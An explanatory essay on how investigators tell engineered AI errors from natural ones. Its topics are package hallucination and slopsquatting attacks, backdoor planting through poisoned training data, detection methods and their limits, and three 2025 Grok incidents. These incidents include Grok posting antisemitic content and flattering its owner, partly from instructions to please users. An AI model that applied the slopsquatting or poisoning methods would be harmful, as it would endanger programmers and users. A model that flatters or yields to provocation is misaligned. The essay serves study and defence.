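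*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The true rates could be higher, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and may have been in the models' training data. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found that on average 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. Giving the models information about real packages reduced this to 11.5%.

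All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names. There are simpler explanations for this than someone planting the names in the training data of several companies. Models from different companies learn from many of the same tutorials, which may use an informal name for a package, and the models can overextend the same naming conventions. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character.

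The choice of reference matters here too. An earlier version of Churilov's list contained 26 names from correct code because he had compared the names that Python programs use to load packages with a list of the names used to install them, and the two can differ.

### Registering an invented name

Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm. In a practice known as slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model many ordinary programming questions, notes which nonexistent package names recur, and publishes malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who follows the model's advice installs that code. Churilov estimates that a search for such names on the scale of his study would cost about $1,160.

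The attacker does not touch the model, its training data or the victim's prompt. The recommendation is still a random failure, but someone has engineered its consequences. The implied claim that a package of that name exists was false, but it becomes true once the name is registered, so the package would pass a simple check against the registry. The claim that the package does what the programmer needs is still false.

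Harmless experiments show that people do install invented packages. The security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept inventing. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. Alibaba copied the false installation command into the documentation of one of its projects.

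In October 2025, a model made up another package name, "react-codeshift", apparently by combining the names of two real packages. The Hacker News' *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (2026) reports that the name spread to 237 GitHub repositories, largely because people copied instruction files for AI agents without checking them. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that a researcher then registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and that downloads followed.

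The evidence is less clear for real attacks. In October 2025, Koi Security linked the package names in a malicious campaign called PhantomRaven to slopsquatting. In August 2026, someone published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls the campaign slopsquatting in its title, but its text says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. The headline of a report by Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, states as fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations. Gridinsoft's *NUL1DROPPER npm Malware Runs When a Package Is Imported* adds that the evidence pointing to Russia is circumstantial.

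The malicious code proves that someone intended harm, but not that any model suggested the names. Researchers could test this by asking popular models ordinary programming questions and checking whether they suggest the names. There is better evidence that such an attack can work. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers used hallucinated names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

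Churilov also tracked 2,282 names that his models had invented. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of them. At least one package contained malware, one was a declared reservation and another was empty. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and he does not infer intent from registration, since researchers and defenders reserve names too.

### What different kinds of evidence can prove

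The most direct test of a suspected cause is to remove it and run the model again. If a chatbot repeats a false claim only when a certain page is among its search results, the page contributed to the error. The comparison needs many runs, because an error that occurs in 10% of runs has about a 35% chance of not appearing in ten. Even a clear result does not show that anyone meant to deceive, because a typo on the page would have the same effect as a planted falsehood.

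Removal can also miss a real cause. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If an attacker had planted 600 and the developer found and removed only 300, the retrained model would probably still have the backdoor, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the removed documents had not caused it. Retraining a large model is also very expensive.

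Testers who suspect a trigger phrase can compare the error rate with and without it while keeping the rest of the input the same. A rise from 1% to 95% would show that the phrase affects the output, but not that anyone planted it. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some OpenAI models behaved erratically when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. The name had its own token in the models' vocabulary but probably appeared very rarely in their training text. It acted much like a trigger, although apparently nobody had planted it.

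Logs can show which account changed a system prompt and when. Records of data provenance (where each training document came from and when) can show whether a model's false claim was in its training data. Dates can also establish the order of events. Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time a model named it, to separate names that people registered later from packages that already existed.

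However, logs seldom show motives, and someone else may have used the account. The company under suspicion often holds the only copy of the logs and decides what to publish. Outsiders may not know which model they tested. Churilov requested one version of DeepSeek's model through its public service, but data returned during the same period listed a different version. Repeating a test on such a service could give a different result because the model had changed.

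Evidence that someone benefits from an error is the weakest of the four kinds. Someone who registers a package name that a model invented benefits from the error without having caused it. A company might likewise gain sales because a chatbot wrongly praises its product. Investigators can use motive to decide where to look for altered instructions or planted pages, but motive can't replace finding them.

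### Searching for a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Researchers need a candidate trigger before they can compare inputs with and without it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs.

In 2019 Bolun Wang and colleagues proposed Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting backdoors in image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to almost any picture. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, that label may have a backdoor. But in 2022 Guanhong Tao and colleagues found similar patterns in models trained in the ordinary way, so an unusually small pattern proves that the model has a weakness but not that someone planted it.

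A language model's internal activity can also help reveal an engineered failure. In 2024 Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models and used simple probes of the models' internal activity to detect them. The researchers trained the probes on generic contrasts, such as the difference between a model answering yes and no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The probes predicted almost perfectly when the models would switch to the planted behaviour. However, Anthropic had built these models for research, and an outside attacker's backdoors might produce different internal activity.

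A Microsoft team led by Blake Bullwinkel reported in 2026 that backdoored models tend to leak parts of the examples used to plant the behaviour. Their software uses the leaked text to reconstruct possible triggers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so most outside testers cannot use it on commercial chatbots.

A clean result from any such scan does not prove that a model is safe. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its inputs and outputs will find. The proof does not show that anyone has put such a backdoor in a commercial chatbot.

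### Can engineered errors teach a detector about natural ones?

Developers often need thousands of labelled errors to train a detector, but natural errors are hard to label. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to mark hallucinated regions in 50 restored images. The experts agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a score of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Engineered errors avoid this problem because the software that creates them records where they are.

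HalluGen starts with a diffusion model that restores sharp brain scans from poor ones. It pushes chosen patches of the image away from the correct result while the model keeps the image realistic. It can create intrinsic errors, which conflict with the measurements, or extrinsic ones, which fit the measurements but not the patient. Kim and colleagues used 1,450 brain-slice images to produce 4,350 restorations, a third of them without an added error. Two experts who tried to tell the altered restorations from ordinary ones were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

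They then trained a detector only on these pictures. It receives a restored image and the original measurement but not the correct image. The table shows how often it ranks a randomly chosen picture with a hallucination as more suspicious than one without.

| Test pictures | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Engineered errors that conflict with the measurements | 91% |
| Engineered errors that fit the measurements | 77% |
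| Outputs of ordinary restoration software | 73% |

The last row covers 300 hand-labelled outputs from three existing programs. The detector did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned something that natural and engineered errors share. It was much less reliable than in the first row, though part of the drop may come from the human labels, since even experts disagree about these errors. The results in the first two rows may be too favourable, because Kim and colleagues say they trained on all 4,350 pictures but also say they tested on a held-out part of them.

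This detector could help a hospital find doubtful scans, but it can't show whether someone caused the errors deliberately. All the hallucinations in its training images were engineered, so it was never trained to distinguish them from natural ones.

### Grok in May, July and November 2025

Three episodes involving Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, show how hard it is to determine what caused an output when the company controls most of the evidence. Outsiders could see Grok's outputs because it replies publicly to posts on the social network X, but they couldn't see everything that had gone into them.

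On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and review changes more strictly.

Independent observations support the first part of this explanation. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and received an answer about white genocide. Many users got the same topic from very different questions, which suggests a common instruction rather than chance or one user's hostile prompt. Some of Grok's replies also mentioned an instruction from its creators, but this is weaker evidence because a language model can invent an explanation of its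 own behaviour. None of this shows who changed the prompt or whether the change was unauthorised, and the public has only xAI's account of both.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that it had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please. A few days later, xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model, active for 16 hours, that had added instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not to fear offending people. The company said it had identified the harmful lines by experimenting with removing them.

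Removal is a strong test, but outsiders could not repeat it on xAI's internal code. They could examine the prompts that xAI had published since May, which showed that the company had recently added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then deleted it on 8 July. This confirms a relevant change at about the right time. But xAI did not include that instruction among the lines it later quoted as the cause, so the public record supports the general explanation without confirming its details.

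The two explanations for July are compatible. An instruction to match a user's tone makes a chatbot easier to provoke, so the error may have required both the instruction and the hostile posts. If so, xAI and the users who deliberately provoked the chatbot both contributed to the error, even if nobody at the company wanted the result.

In November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and made other extravagant claims in his favor. Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting". Some users certainly tried to get ridiculous answers once the first ones spread, but others asked fairly plain questions. When TechCrunch asked Grok to choose between Musk and professional baseball players, Grok usually chose Musk, though not over Shohei Ohtani. Such a question is leading because it names Musk as an option, but it hardly forces Grok to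 choose him.

A third explanation is that Grok could have favoured Musk in comparisons because it associated itself with him, even without hostile users or a secret instruction. In July, Simon Willison had found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when he asked for its own view on a controversial subject, though he saw no instruction to do so in its system prompt. He suggested that the model connected its identity with xAI, and xAI with Musk.

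Testers could have distinguished these explanations by putting the same questions to the November version many times, replacing Musk's name with those of other executives. If Grok flattered whoever the question named, the prompts would be the main cause. If it flattered only Musk, the cause would be in the model or its instructions, and only xAI's training records and prompt logs could show whether someone had put it there.
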